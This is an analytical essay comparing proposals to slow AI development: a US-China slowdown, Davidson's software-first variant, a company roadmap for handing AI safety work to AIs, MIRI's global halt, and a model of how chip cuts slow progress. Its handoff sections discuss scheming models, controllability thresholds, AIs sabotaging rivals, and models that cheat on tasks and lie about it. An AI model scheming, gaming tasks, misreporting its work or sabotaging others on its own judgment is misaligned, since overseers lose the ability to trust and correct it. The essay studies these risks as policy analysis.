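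A freeze would need to cover chip research as well as chip production. Another commenter warned that if chip design kept improving during a long halt, the world could build far more computing power when the halt ended. That would recreate the overhang even if no data centres were built during the halt.

### Which choice is easier to undo

Davidson argues for starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse. Nobody yet knows whether the threat to destroy data centres can be made fast and reliable, whether inspectors can eliminate secret projects, or whether useful algorithms can be made worthless to small projects. Governments will learn more during the slowdown. If they start with software and find that they cannot align opaque models, they can still build more chips, although that will take some time. But if they start with hardware and then cannot verify the deal, they will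 have to destroy data centres and factories worth enormous sums, which Davidson expects them to refuse to do.

This is the strongest part of his case, but he treats software progress as easier to reverse than it is. A government can destroy chips but can't make researchers forget an algorithm, and a discovery that leaks in the first few years would stay available to everyone after a switch to hardware. The argument works best if the early software progress is small and well guarded. *AI 2040* calls for publishing almost all of it, so adopting Davidson's order would probably mean giving up much of the plan's transparency.

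Davidson is also wary of the plan because it strengthens China. China's share of computing power rises from 8% to 20%, and it gets the leading algorithms because they are published. If the agreement then collapses and nobody destroys the data centres, China has a much better chance of winning the race, which Davidson fears would end in a single global dictator. He still thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

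### How dangerous the world is without a deal

Whether the overhang is worth accepting depends on what would happen without a slowdown. Davidson reasons that if an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. But if, without a slowdown, chips would be too scarce for an explosion and the risk of extinction would be 10%, the plan could make things much worse. He does not commit to either scenario.

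The authors' estimates allow a rough calculation. They give an international slowdown about a 50% chance of collapsing or degrading significantly within ten years. The co-author who puts the chance of a great future under a well-run plan at 95% leaves a 5% risk if it holds. Counting everything short of a great future as a disaster, which is too harsh, the plan beats no slowdown if

0.5 × risk after a collapse + 0.5 × 5% < risk with no slowdown

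| Risk with no slowdown | Whose figure | Highest risk after a collapse at which the plan still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | The co-author of *AI 2040* | Any, even certain disaster |
| 45% | Greenblatt, for Plan D | 85% |
| 10% | Davidson's optimistic case | 15% |

For the co-author, then, the plan is worth trying even if every collapse is fatal. Greenblatt's figure leaves a fairly wide margin. For someone who starts from 10%, the plan is worth trying only if a collapse is nearly as safe as never having had a deal, which is hard to believe with 10,000 times as many chips in the world. These thresholds compare the plan with doing nothing. A slowdown that relied on software would also reduce the risk, so the plan has to do better than the thresholds to beat Davidson's alternative. Kokotajlo is less confident than his co-author. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the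 ending*, he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan, which is more than the entire risk in Davidson's optimistic case.

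## The case for spending a short lead on supervised AI research, then deferring to AIs

*AI 2040* and Davidson's alternative both need the United States and China to make an agreement and keep it. Greenblatt and Larsen have also planned for the case where they don't. Their alignment roadmap, a supplement to *AI 2040*, is written for a company that leads its competitors by one to twelve months and whose leaders would give up some of that lead to reduce the risk of AI takeover. Greenblatt calls this Plan C. The company would train stronger models until they are just capable enough to do all the safety work themselves. It would then stop, use the models under supervision to work out how to make them trustworthy, and hand over to them before its competitors catch up.

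Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft and don't claim that following it would be safe. They write that takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome, because a few months of safety work can't provide much assurance. They recommend the roadmap to companies that can't get more time, but expect real companies to do something much less reasonable. The roadmap would also suit a US government willing to regulate AI companies as strictly as it could without losing to China, but unwilling to sabotage Chinese projects.

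### From preparation to handoff

The roadmap has four phases.

| Phase | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | AIs speed up AI research labour about threefold |
| Mitigation and elicitation | That threefold speed-up | The company stops making its AIs generally more capable |
| Pause | By default, AIs reach the minimum handoff capability | The company hands over to the AIs |
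| After the handoff | The handoff | No fixed end |

During the preparation phase, AIs are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research. The phase ends at around the threefold speed-up, or if AIs can do virtually all the work that a fairly senior research engineer at an AI company did in early 2025. From then on, AIs could transform safety research, but a scheming AI could also do serious damage, so the company needs safeguards, which the roadmap calls mitigation. It also needs elicitation, which means getting a model to work as well as it can. Elicitation is harder in safety research than in programming because people often can't tell good safety research from research that only looks good.

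The minimum handoff capability is the level of general ability at which a model could take over AI development and safety work if it were aligned and the company had trained it to fill any narrow gaps in its skills. An untrustworthy model, even a scheming one, could therefore reach this level. The company stops there because it no longer needs a smarter model, but it still needs to align the model and make it better at the particular work it will take over.

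Nobody knows where this threshold lies, and Larsen's 80% interval for how much AIs would speed up AI research at that point is 5-fold to 100-fold. The threshold depends heavily on how well AIs handle conceptual work, meaning research on vague or philosophical questions whose answers are hard to check. If they remain bad at it, they will have to be extraordinarily good at everything else to be good enough at safety research. That makes the plan harder to follow, because the company has to recognise the threshold while its models are improving quickly.

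The pause uses most of the lead, but the AIs need some of it after the handoff. Redwood Research guesses that with about a month's lead, AIs that start out sufficiently aligned and competent would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks. On that guess, a company six months ahead when it pauses can spend five months preparing, while a company one month ahead has no time to prepare. But the estimate applies only if the preparation succeeds, which is most of the problem.

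After the handoff, the AIs still have to deal with the company's competitors, who may be about to build a misaligned superintelligence. If the AIs have found a way to align such systems that takes little extra time or resources, they can share it, and the competitors have little reason to refuse it. If the method takes much more time or resources, competitors in a race won't use it. The AIs would then have to stay ahead of the competitors, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. The roadmap's examples of sabotage include the company taking over the world, which many people would consider a catastrophe.

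### Why the pause comes late

Pausing later would give the company stronger AI researchers and more realistic models to study, and these advantages by themselves would favour going past the minimum handoff capability. Greenblatt and Larsen would stop at that minimum because they expect human understanding to be the bottleneck from that point on. While people supervise the research, they have to follow it well enough to be confident that it is right. A smarter AI would spend more of its time waiting for them, so the company would take on more danger and get little extra research.

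The plan also assumes that the company can contain its AIs until it pauses. Greenblatt and Larsen use the term "maximum controllable AI" for the highest capability level at which safeguards still work without being too burdensome. They expect this level to be above the minimum handoff capability, but they aren't sure. If it is below, a company that keeps scaling will be running models it can't reliably contain. They would accept some of this risk to have more time at the threshold, where they think the work matters most.

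A company with an unusually large lead could pause earlier as well as at the threshold. A company with poor security could do the same if Chinese progress depended mostly on stolen American models and algorithms, because slowing down would also slow the Chinese projects and the company would lose little of its lead. In that case, Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that US companies might go as fast as China would have gone without the stolen work. They might never stop, but they would still gain time.

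The company should go further before handing over if its safeguards work on smarter AIs and people can keep up with the research, or if it is confident that it has a way to prevent scheming at a higher capability level. It might also need stronger AIs for a purpose other than a handoff. Under Plan D, where a small safety team has no power to stop the company, the team may have to wait for stronger models before it can finish even basic preparations.

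A company that wants to keep scaling could easily persuade itself that one of these exceptions applies. Redwood expects companies to be biased towards further scaling, possibly using safety as the excuse, and to delay the handoff because it sounds more frightening than building a stronger model. Redwood therefore favours handing over near the minimum capability as a strong default, even though a smarter AI might have some advantages.

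### Handing over on purpose

Companies may never clearly decide to hand over to AIs. Greenblatt and Larsen expect them to train models beyond the thresholds while keeping people formally in charge, until the people can no longer follow what is happening. Both think it would be safer to measure the thresholds and then transfer responsibility deliberately.

In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), a draft for discussion, Kokotajlo distinguishes between handing over trust and handing over decisions. A company hands over trust when the AIs could do it great harm if they chose to. It hands over decisions when the AIs in effect make them, even if a person still signs off. For example, a programmer has handed over trust if an AI writes most of a program and could hide a security flaw there that the programmer couldn't find. If the programmer also accepts whatever the AI suggests about how to build the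 program, they have handed over decisions too.

A company can trust its AIs without letting them make decisions. Kokotajlo compares this to a board choosing a chief executive. The board may be sure that a candidate would never lie or disobey, but still not want that person in charge because their values or attitude to risk are too different. The AI Futures Project expects the people who run AI programmes to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. For a time, AIs could then be able to take over the world but not be allowed to use their abilities on the problems that make the situation dangerous.

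Greenblatt commented that he has in mind handing almost all decisions to AIs, at least for safety within an AI company. Kokotajlo's draft has a rule of thumb that people should hand over trust only to trustworthy AIs. Greenblatt disagreed, because he thinks it will plausibly be right to hand over trust even while there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, since the alternatives will be worse. Kokotajlo had allowed that this could be right, but he urged Greenblatt not to make it sound normal.

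Another commenter doubted that anyone could say when trust had been handed to AIs. A company's employees could destroy it by acting together, but we don't usually say that the shareholders have handed trust over to them, because the employees have other incentives and face various checks. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight the AIs are under, and whether one AI or several competing ones hold power. That seems like a better way to describe a gradual transfer. But Greenblatt and Larsen want companies to avoid a gradual transfer, and a company can't do that unless it can tell when it is giving up control.

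### Using AI labour to buy time

From the second phase on, the company also uses its AIs to get more time. The AIs can make governments more willing to accept the burdens of a delay, reduce those burdens, or lengthen the company's lead directly. If this goes well enough, governments may adopt Plan A or B, and the company would no longer have to risk a handoff within months.

Better verification would make an international agreement easier to enforce. AIs could help design chips that show how their owners use them, and search for secret projects. They could also run inside a rival's data centre and report only whether the rival is keeping the agreement, which might help with Carlsmith's worry that inspectors would learn a developer's secrets.

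Verification research may also be easier for people to check than alignment research. They can have one team of AIs design a verification system and see whether another team can defeat it, but they have no similar test for arguments about how a superintelligence would behave. If the company can't yet trust its AIs, verification might therefore be one of the better things for them to work on.

Demonstrations of what AIs can do and how they can go wrong could make governments take the danger more seriously. The most persuasive evidence would probably be a real model caught scheming. Greenblatt and Larsen advise companies to keep records of any such incident that outsiders can verify, since a foreign government might suspect the company of staging it. They aren't confident that even strong evidence would be enough, because the US government might remain unconvinced or be too badly organised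 to arrange a slowdown. They therefore think companies should also prepare for a situation in which companies repeatedly catch their models scheming and keep using them anyway.

AIs could also help governments directly, by helping to stop the spread of dangerous models or by developing weapons, such as missiles and drones for attacking data centres. Greenblatt and Larsen hope the more exotic weapons won't be necessary, and they point out that misaligned AIs might seize whatever they helped build.

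The main difficulty is that AIs may not be very useful for military work, surveillance or cyber operations until well after they have become useful for AI research. By then, the company may have only months left, and governments rarely negotiate and set up an agreement that quickly. Carlsmith points out that AI labour is hard to apply to politics, which is another reason not to rely on it here.

### The argument for handing over early

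In September 2026, a reader of Greenblatt's work diagrammed the argument for an early handoff. The diagram describes a company whose AIs do well at programming and mathematics, where people can check the answers. Tests have found no serious misalignment, but the AIs might be hiding it, or might do poor work where nobody can check it. Meanwhile, a rival is close to an intelligence explosion of its own. The company wants to minimise the sum of the risk that its own AIs take over and the risk that it fails to deal with outside dangers.

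It can adjust the amount of training, evaluation and oversight. More training makes the AIs more capable, so they can deal with more of the outside dangers, but it also makes them better at scheming and perhaps more inclined to scheme. More time spent evaluating and correcting the AIs makes scheming less likely but doesn't reduce their ability to scheme. More oversight limits what a scheming AI could do, but it also slows the work. Training and evaluation both use up the lead, leaving less of it for the AIs to work on the outside dangers.

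The argument depends heavily on the claim that oversight takes a lot of human effort. To check conceptual research properly, people would have to read it, learn the new methods and develop their own sense of which ideas are promising, which is almost as hard as doing the research. The diagram's author thinks a technique like debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides and a person judges, might let people supervise ten times as much work as they could do themselves, but not a hundred times.

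Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a company has a six-month lead, and dealing with the outside dangers would take the human field thirty years. If oversight holds the AIs to ten times human speed, they will do five years' worth of work by the deadline. Without oversight, if they work at a hundred times human speed, they will finish in 3.6 months, which leaves 2.4 months for training and evaluation. (The diagram's author assumes an even heavier workload, of 100 to 500 times what people could do within the lead.)

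Without oversight, nothing stops a scheming AI, so the company needs to be as sure as it can that its AIs aren't scheming. The diagram's author therefore recommends weaker models. They are less able to fool the company's tests, probably less inclined to scheme, and ready sooner, which leaves more time to evaluate them. The author thinks training much stronger AIs and supervising them closely could be more dangerous, though it may well feel safer, because stronger models are more likely to be scheming.

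Delay can also force the company to scale further. Suppose it spends four of its six months on evaluation. The AIs then have two months left and would have to work at 180 times human speed. They can't work that fast, so the company spends another month training a stronger model. With one month left, that model would have to work at 360 times human speed, and evaluating it would use up part of the month.

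Redwood gives a different reason for not waiting for faster AIs. If people need a few months to prepare for the handoff, that preparation takes up most of the time, however fast the AIs are. If preparation takes three months and the remaining work would take people a year, AIs 20 times as fast as people would finish that work in about 18 days, and AIs 500 times as fast would finish it in less than a day. The faster AIs would shorten the whole process only from 109 days to 92, and they would be much more dangerous.

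But this reasoning works only if fairly little work remains after the handoff. With thirty years' worth of work left, the slower AIs would need 18 months, longer than any lead that Plan C allows. Redwood answers that the first AIs can decide for themselves whether to hand over to faster successors. They only need to be good enough to make each generation better aligned and wiser than the last. AIs that people had never evaluated would then do most of the work, and its quality would depend on whether the first generation had judged its successors correctly.

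All this makes conceptual ability especially valuable. If safety researchers could improve it separately, with better training tasks and tests, a smaller model would be good enough for the handoff. Companies are likely to neglect it because it brings in less money than programming and is harder to train for. The improvement would also make a misaligned AI somewhat better at reasoning about its own goals and about how to evade people's tests. The diagram's author expects only part of the gain to carry over to scheming, because a schemer also has to hide its reasoning.

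That favours improving the models' reasoning only if the company then stops scaling sooner. If it trains until a fixed date regardless of what its models can do, it ends up with a model of the same size that is better at scheming. If it never hands the research over to AIs, the people checking the work remain the bottleneck, so better reasoning adds risk but little output.

### When an early mistake can't be undone

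The diagram's author lists several ways in which the argument could fail. The most serious is that it assumes that handing over to scheming AIs after one month is no worse than doing so after six. An early takeover would remove the chance that, in those five months, governments act, companies agree to slow down, or the rival runs into trouble.

Suppose the company estimates a 30% chance of catastrophe if it hands over after one month. If it waits until the sixth month, the chance is 35%, because the AIs have less time to deal with the rival. An early handoff looks better. Now suppose that there is some chance of the danger from the rival disappearing in the meantime, and that the company could then take its time and reduce the risk to 5%. Waiting is the better choice if that chance is more than one in six. (These figures are also invented.)

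A one-in-six chance of rescue isn't obviously too high for a period when governments would be seeing dramatic evidence of what AIs can do. The work on buying time is meant to raise this chance, so the more it succeeds, the weaker the case for handing over quickly. An early handoff makes most sense when rescue is unlikely and the company can confirm that its deadline is real. But in a race, companies will often believe that a rival is three months away without being able to confirm it.

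The assumption that weaker models are safer might also be wrong. Some scheming seems to result from badly designed training tasks and careless grading. If larger models learn from fewer examples, people could put more effort into each example, so a larger model might be less inclined to scheme.

The risk of theft strengthens the case for an early handoff, because a weaker model is less worth stealing and the company would lose much of its lead if a rival stole a very capable one. The risk of a coup also complicates the argument, because a company's leaders or a government could use AIs with excellent strategic judgement to seize power. Oversight would offer little protection, since the same people would control it.

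The whole argument also assumes a reasonable company, since one that intends to race regardless won't pause at any threshold. The diagram's author suspects that this kind of reasoning depends on too many unknowns to guide strategy well, and that it might be wiser to follow robust rules, such as not doing things that seem likely to directly cause a catastrophe. The author's best guess is still that Greenblatt and Larsen are broadly right.

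### Alternatives to a handoff

If aligning the AIs looks too hard, a responsible company could stop scaling and let its competitors overtake it. Greenblatt and Larsen call this self-immolation. Stopping would free all the company's resources for safety research, which the company could pass on to whoever eventually hands over to AIs. It would also show governments that the company means what it says about the danger. *Ten people on the inside* similarly suggests that responsible companies already behind an irresponsible leader should perhaps concentrate on safety research the leader can import.

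The leader might not use the research, or might use it badly. Greenblatt and Larsen take this concern seriously, but warn that it is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead to believe. They think chief executives are very unlikely to choose self-immolation, although in hindsight it may prove to have been the obviously right choice.

Another possibility is whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human mind on a computer. Emulated researchers could work at AI speeds, and nobody would have to trust an AI's judgement on questions that are hard to check. The roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years once fairly powerful AIs were available and might eventually cost trillions of dollars. That makes it almost hopeless under Plan C and very hard under Plan B. A company that tried it might first use supervised AIs to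 learn how to prevent scheming, then use non-scheming AIs to develop the emulations.

Greenblatt and Larsen also mention using controlled AIs to gain a military advantage and, through it, much more time. This approach would work far better with the US government's support. Redwood would be content with a pause of several decades in which people did the alignment research themselves, but thinks that both this and emulation are probably harder to achieve than a successful handoff.

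## The case for a halt that does not depend on AI researchers

*AI 2040*, Davidson's alternative and the Plan C roadmap all count on AIs stronger than today's to do much of the alignment research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for more than 20 years, thinks nobody should build those AIs yet. It wants AI development to stop altogether until people have solved the alignment problem.

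MIRI has campaigned for a global halt since 2024. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four ways the world might handle AI, including today's light regulation and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's projects. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, in which countries build the means to switch off dangerous AI work and then halt it. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) repeats that judgement. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. He would stop the training of general-purpose AI but keep specialised work, such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

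The case for a halt doesn't need odds that high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, includes a full draft treaty. It argues that governments should refuse even a 10% risk of extinction, since they already impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely.

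### Why automated alignment research looks circular

The argument starts from the claim that alignment is not on track. Training adjusts billions of weights automatically, and nobody can read an AI's goals from them or write a chosen goal into them. Scher and colleagues point out that companies still can't reliably stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stop models from cheating on tasks and lying about it. Those problems should be far easier than aligning a superintelligence, and people might not survive a failed attempt at that. Most people who have proposed other slowdown plans would agree. Greenblatt and Larsen think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of their own roadmap.

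Scher and colleagues also argue that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous. They expect that the first AIs with human-level general ability may be too weak to solve it quickly. Stronger AIs would have a better chance, but building them means taking the risk that the research was supposed to remove.

*AI 2040* disagrees with MIRI mainly in holding that there is a range in which AIs are strong enough to do the research and people can still contain them. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one side split this into two claims. The first is that, with enough transparency and time, control will work up to about the level of the best human experts. The second is that, if it does, people and AIs will solve alignment within a couple of years. If only the second claim is wrong, the plan takes longer, but if the first is wrong, the world has to pause at a lower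 level of AI capability, where control still works. A sceptic replied that control may already have stopped working when companies introduced reasoning models.

Greenblatt and Larsen also expect control to last long enough, though they are less sure of it. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that early human-level AIs will be either aligned or safely usable while misaligned. They defend this claim only briefly and refer to long debates elsewhere, although it is the claim on which the two camps differ most and so the one that most needs support.

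The last claim is that people would hand alignment to AIs because they couldn't solve it themselves, so they may be unable to tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one. Redwood largely accepts this, and the case for an early handoff relies on it. But Redwood argues that people don't need to check every result if they can establish that the AI producing them is trustworthy. *AI 2040* relies more on years of public scrutiny, with rival AIs checking each other's work.

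To accept an AI's solution, people have to know either that the solution is right or that the AI is aligned, and finding out either one seems to be a large part of the alignment problem. The plan therefore looks circular, but it is circular only if aligning an AI researcher is about as hard as aligning a superintelligence. If a human-level AI is easier to align, because people can study it closely and survive its mistakes, it could help align a slightly stronger one, and so on. The halt's supporters would then have to make the weaker claim that nobody has shown the first step to be safe. Scher and colleagues more or less argue this. They allow that a detailed plan, carried out with much more caution than companies show today, might work, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

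### What the agreement would forbid

The United States and China would lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every country, because a halt that bound only the cautious countries would leave the others free to continue. The coalition would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run can use.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
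| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |

The upper limit is below the compute used to train models that anyone can already download. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Companies could keep running existing models, and governments could change the limits later.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If an H100 performs roughly 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster just under the cap could therefore easily break the monitoring rule, but it would need years to train anything on the scale of the banned models.

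These limits stay meaningful only if algorithms stop improving. Scher and colleagues, relying on Ho and colleagues' estimate, assume that algorithms improve threefold a year. At that rate, in about 15 months a training run at the upper limit would match DeepSeek-R1, and in two and a half years one chip would do work that takes 16 today. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

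The real rate may be even higher. According to a December 2025 post listed on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog, the computation needed to match an existing capability might fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, the 16-chip job would fit on one chip in about eight months.

The agreement therefore also bans research aimed at more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. They say they aren't happy about restricting research but see no alternative.

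That involves the surveillance that worries Carlsmith, which would have to continue for as long as the halt did. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse it, but argue that without a halt, one to ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be far worse for political freedom.

### Chips as a liability

In *AI 2040*, more chips allow more safety researchers, experiments and monitors. Under a halt, the extra chips would not go toward stronger AI researchers, and some supporters think theoretical alignment work hardly needs chips. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion expected computing power to be useless for such work for decades, so they thought the fewer chips in the world, the better. A growing stock of chips would mainly help a country that broke the agreement.

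The MIRI proposal stops short of that conclusion and does not cap the total number of chips. The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and control their use, so people could keep the AI services they have. Scher and colleagues call this a compromise. They admit that a country that ignored the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly. If the coalition had decommissioned the chips and the supply chain, that country might need a decade or more.

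Another participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion would go that far, proposing that governments destroy a large share of AI chips, the chip factories, the most advanced lithography machines (which print the finest patterns on chips), and the equipment for making those machines. Governments would also disperse the engineering teams so that their know-how was lost. The participant thinks rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge AIs again would then take 10 to 20 years. Stock markets would crash, but the participant expects even the temporary shutdown in *AI 2040* to cause a crash 30 to 50% as large.

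This would remove almost all of Davidson's dry tinder. It would also be very hard to undo if researchers found a few years in that they needed large experiments after all.

### Would early safety research carry over?

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) records an early form of the main objection to stopping now. If safety work is best done just before someone builds dangerous AI, the world should get as close to that point as it can and then stop. Critics of a pause compare early safety research to trying to improve a jet engine by studying a propeller plane.

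Suppose each new generation of AI has a 25% chance of making earlier safety findings inapplicable. The 25% is a critic's illustration, and nobody has measured it. Findings made one generation before the dangerous systems would have a 75% chance of still applying, and findings made four generations before would have a 32% chance (0.75 to the fourth power). An hour of research four generations before would therefore be worth less than half as much as an hour one generation before.

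Supporters of a halt reply that research that fails on the next model would never have been good enough for a superintelligence. They would use the time to look for principles that hold for systems nobody has built yet, or at least for a reliable way to tell when a safeguard has stopped working. This is the right standard, but their argument doesn't show that anyone can meet it by studying today's models.

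Pausing late also has this problem, because findings from expert-level AIs still have to carry over to superintelligence, and mistakes at that stage may be fatal. An early halt leaves a larger gap between the AIs studied and superintelligence, so I expect the objection weakens the case for halting early but isn't decisive.

### What people would do with the time

A pause at today's level could also waste the time if people can't make progress without stronger AIs. Its supporters answer that people have put very little effort into theoretical work on alignment compared with the rest of AI. MIRI itself worked on the problem for two decades without solving it, which could mean that the effort was too small, or that people can't solve it unaided in any period governments would tolerate.

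Researchers could still run existing models and train small ones during a halt, so they would have some AI help. Some supporters of a halt doubt that more help would make much difference, because they think alignment research is held back by work that AIs don't do well and won't soon. If they are right, *AI 2040* accepts the danger of expert-level AI for fairly little benefit, but a halt gives up most of the available safety labour if they are wrong.

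Another suggestion is to use the halt to make people more intelligent. An *AI 2040* author said in the AI Futures Project's discussion that raising the whole population by three standard deviations of IQ would take at least about 40 years. A small group might be enhanced sooner, but its members might simply race to build AI faster, and many people at the leading AI companies are already very intelligent. A researcher who co-wrote a plan to edit adults' genes now calls it very overoptimistic and expects better results from changes made before birth, perhaps within a couple of decades. The children would then have to grow up, so this approach suits only a very long halt.

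A company could put people to work on safety much sooner. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one company stops capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if no one else stops. This would add safety researchers without a treaty, but the pause could end long before MIRI's conditions for restarting were met.

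Scher and colleagues also explain why they wouldn't delay a pause to get stronger AI help first. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once someone has trained one, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new models. An AI that can do AI research could also find better algorithms that make up for a shortage of chips, which would undermine the agreement.

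### Deciding when to restart

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in their field, and experts would have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. Scher and colleagues plan for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think five years might reduce the risk a great deal but might not be enough.

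A good record on weak systems may be poor evidence about superintelligence, though, so experts could disagree indefinitely about whether the conditions hold. An *AI 2040* author worries that talks on restarting could drag on for years while a secret project slowly catches up.

Supporters of a halt answer that a gradual slowdown requires someone to decide at every step whether the next model is safe, and the fact that the last one killed nobody is weak evidence that it is. A pause also doesn't have to be permanent. If theory stalls and researchers need stronger AIs, governments can let capability rise slowly, perhaps stopping at each level until people understand the systems they have. That answer is fair, but it gives up some of the independence from AI researchers that made the halt attractive, and governments would have to make the fine judgements about safety that a simple ban lets them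 avoid.

### If the agreement breaks down

One co-author of *AI 2040* prefers the halt to Plans B, C and D but ranks it below Plan A, mainly because international agreements may collapse or stop working. If a deal fails after three years, Plan A will have used that time to get research out of stronger AIs, while a halt will have achieved much less. The co-author also guesses that better AIs could help keep an agreement stable, but isn't confident, because faster progress could also destabilise it.

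The strength of this reply depends on what happens to the chips. If safety research ran at 1.2 times normal speed under a halt and 5 times under Plan A (both figures are invented), three years would produce 3.6 human-speed years of research under the halt and 15 under Plan A. The co-author is clearly right if the race then restarts at once in both cases. But if governments had dismantled the chip industry and rebuilding it took ten years, researchers under the halt would have 13 years and produce 15.6 human-speed years of research. With a 20-year rebuild, they would produce 27.6. On Davidson's figures, a race after three years of Plan A's hardware growth would run about 25 times as fast.

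The AI Futures Project side replied that the dismantling proposal would be better than no deal, but that a slow race after the deal collapses is still less useful if nobody has used capable AIs for safety work in the meantime. This holds if those AIs speed up the research much more than fivefold and people can rely on the results.

The proposer expects a serious halt to last much longer than three years anyway, and hopes that the great powers will be on friendlier terms by then. Grace gives some support to the idea that restraint can last, with examples such as human cloning, which countries have barely pursued even without an explicit agreement. But governments never expected cloning to bring them anything like the money or military power they expect from AI.

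The *AI 2040* co-author concedes that a halt is simpler to run, and that governments are more likely to cause a catastrophe under Plan A by misjudging how fast to go. If the agreement were unlikely to fail, the co-author would rate the two plans about equally and might prefer the halt, but would still aim to build superintelligence within roughly 30 to 100 years.

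## How much calendar time a slowdown buys and how long it lasts

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen wants the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. MIRI would wait longer, and a company that slows down alone might gain a few months. Any of them could get less time than they hope for if capability keeps rising quickly under the limit or people stop keeping to it. Forecasters have models of how much a limit would slow progress, but they have mostly judgement, and a few short pauses that companies tried in 2026, to estimate how long it would last.

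### Cutting the chips to a tenth

Suppose a leading company loses nine tenths of the chips it uses to train models, run experiments and run AI researchers. Its progress would probably slow by less than a factor of ten, because it could still improve its software to get more out of its remaining chips.

The company keeps the models it has already trained, so its capability doesn't fall. But a new algorithm improves only the training that uses it, and the company now has to do that training on a tenth of the chips. Many forecasting models wrongly apply the efficiency of today's software to all past training computation as well. For a sudden cut in chips, they predict either that the company loses most of its capability overnight or that it hardly slows down.

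A better model treats capability as a stock of effective compute. Each year the company adds to the stock its hardware (computation per year) multiplied by its software efficiency, so

growth rate of capability = hardware × software / capability so far

Software improves with research effort, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

growth rate of software = research effort / difficulty

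Suppose research effort is proportional to hardware raised to the power a, and difficulty is proportional to software raised to the power b. While hardware stays fixed, the growth rates of software and capability converge. Capability growth speeds up when software is growing faster than capability and slows down when software is growing more slowly.

Now compare the company after a k-fold cut with the same company without the cut, at the same level of capability. Call the slowdown N. The company with fewer chips takes longer to reach that level, and by then its software is more efficient, say by a factor of m. The capability equation gives N = k / m, since it has k times less hardware but m times better software. The software equation gives N = k^a × m^b, since it does less research and has already found more of the easy ideas. Replacing m with k / N and solving gives

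N = k^((a + b) / (1 + b))

If ideas never get harder to find (b = 0), the slowdown equals the loss of research effort, k^a. If they get harder extremely quickly, software can't make up for any of the lost hardware, so a tenfold cut in hardware makes progress ten times slower.

The AI Futures Project estimates, partly from a survey of AI researchers, that ten times as much computing power for experiments gives about 2.5 times as much research effort. That makes a about 0.4. With b = 1.7, a tenfold cut gives

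N = 10^(2.1 / 2.7) ≈ 6

In this example, progress is ten times slower just after the cut, then gradually recovers to a sixth of the speed it would have had without the cut. It recovers because the company's software eventually becomes about 1.7 times as efficient at each level of capability as it would have been without the cut, while the company still has only a tenth of the chips.

Simulations with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model also give a median slowdown of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The median is about five if the cut comes two years before AIs can take over the programming at an AI company. These figures compare the company with one whose chips and staff stop growing at the same moment. The slowdown would be larger compared with a company that keeps expanding.

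The simulations treat AI progress as one continuous training run. Real companies sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, which is much slower with a tenth of the chips, so the true slowdown may be larger. The simulations also spread the cut evenly over training, experiments and AI researchers. A company free to choose would probably find a better split and lose less progress.

The value of b is harder to estimate than a. If software has been improving at a steady rate, difficulty must have grown as fast as research effort, which allows a rough check. By the AI Futures Project's figures, computing power for experiments triples each year and research staff doubles, which together raise research effort about 1.8-fold. Ho and colleagues put software progress at 2.8-fold a year. For difficulty to keep pace with effort, b would have to be about 0.6, and a tenfold cut would then slow progress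 about fourfold. If software now improves tenfold a year, as some forecasters think, the slowdown is only a little over threefold. This check leaves out a lot that the simulations include, but it suggests that six may be optimistic.

| Cut in chips | b = 0 | b = 0.6 | b = 1.7 | Very large b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a half | 1.3 times slower | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| To a tenth | 2.5 | 4.2 | 6 | 10 |
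| To a hundredth | 6.3 | 18 | 36 | 100 |

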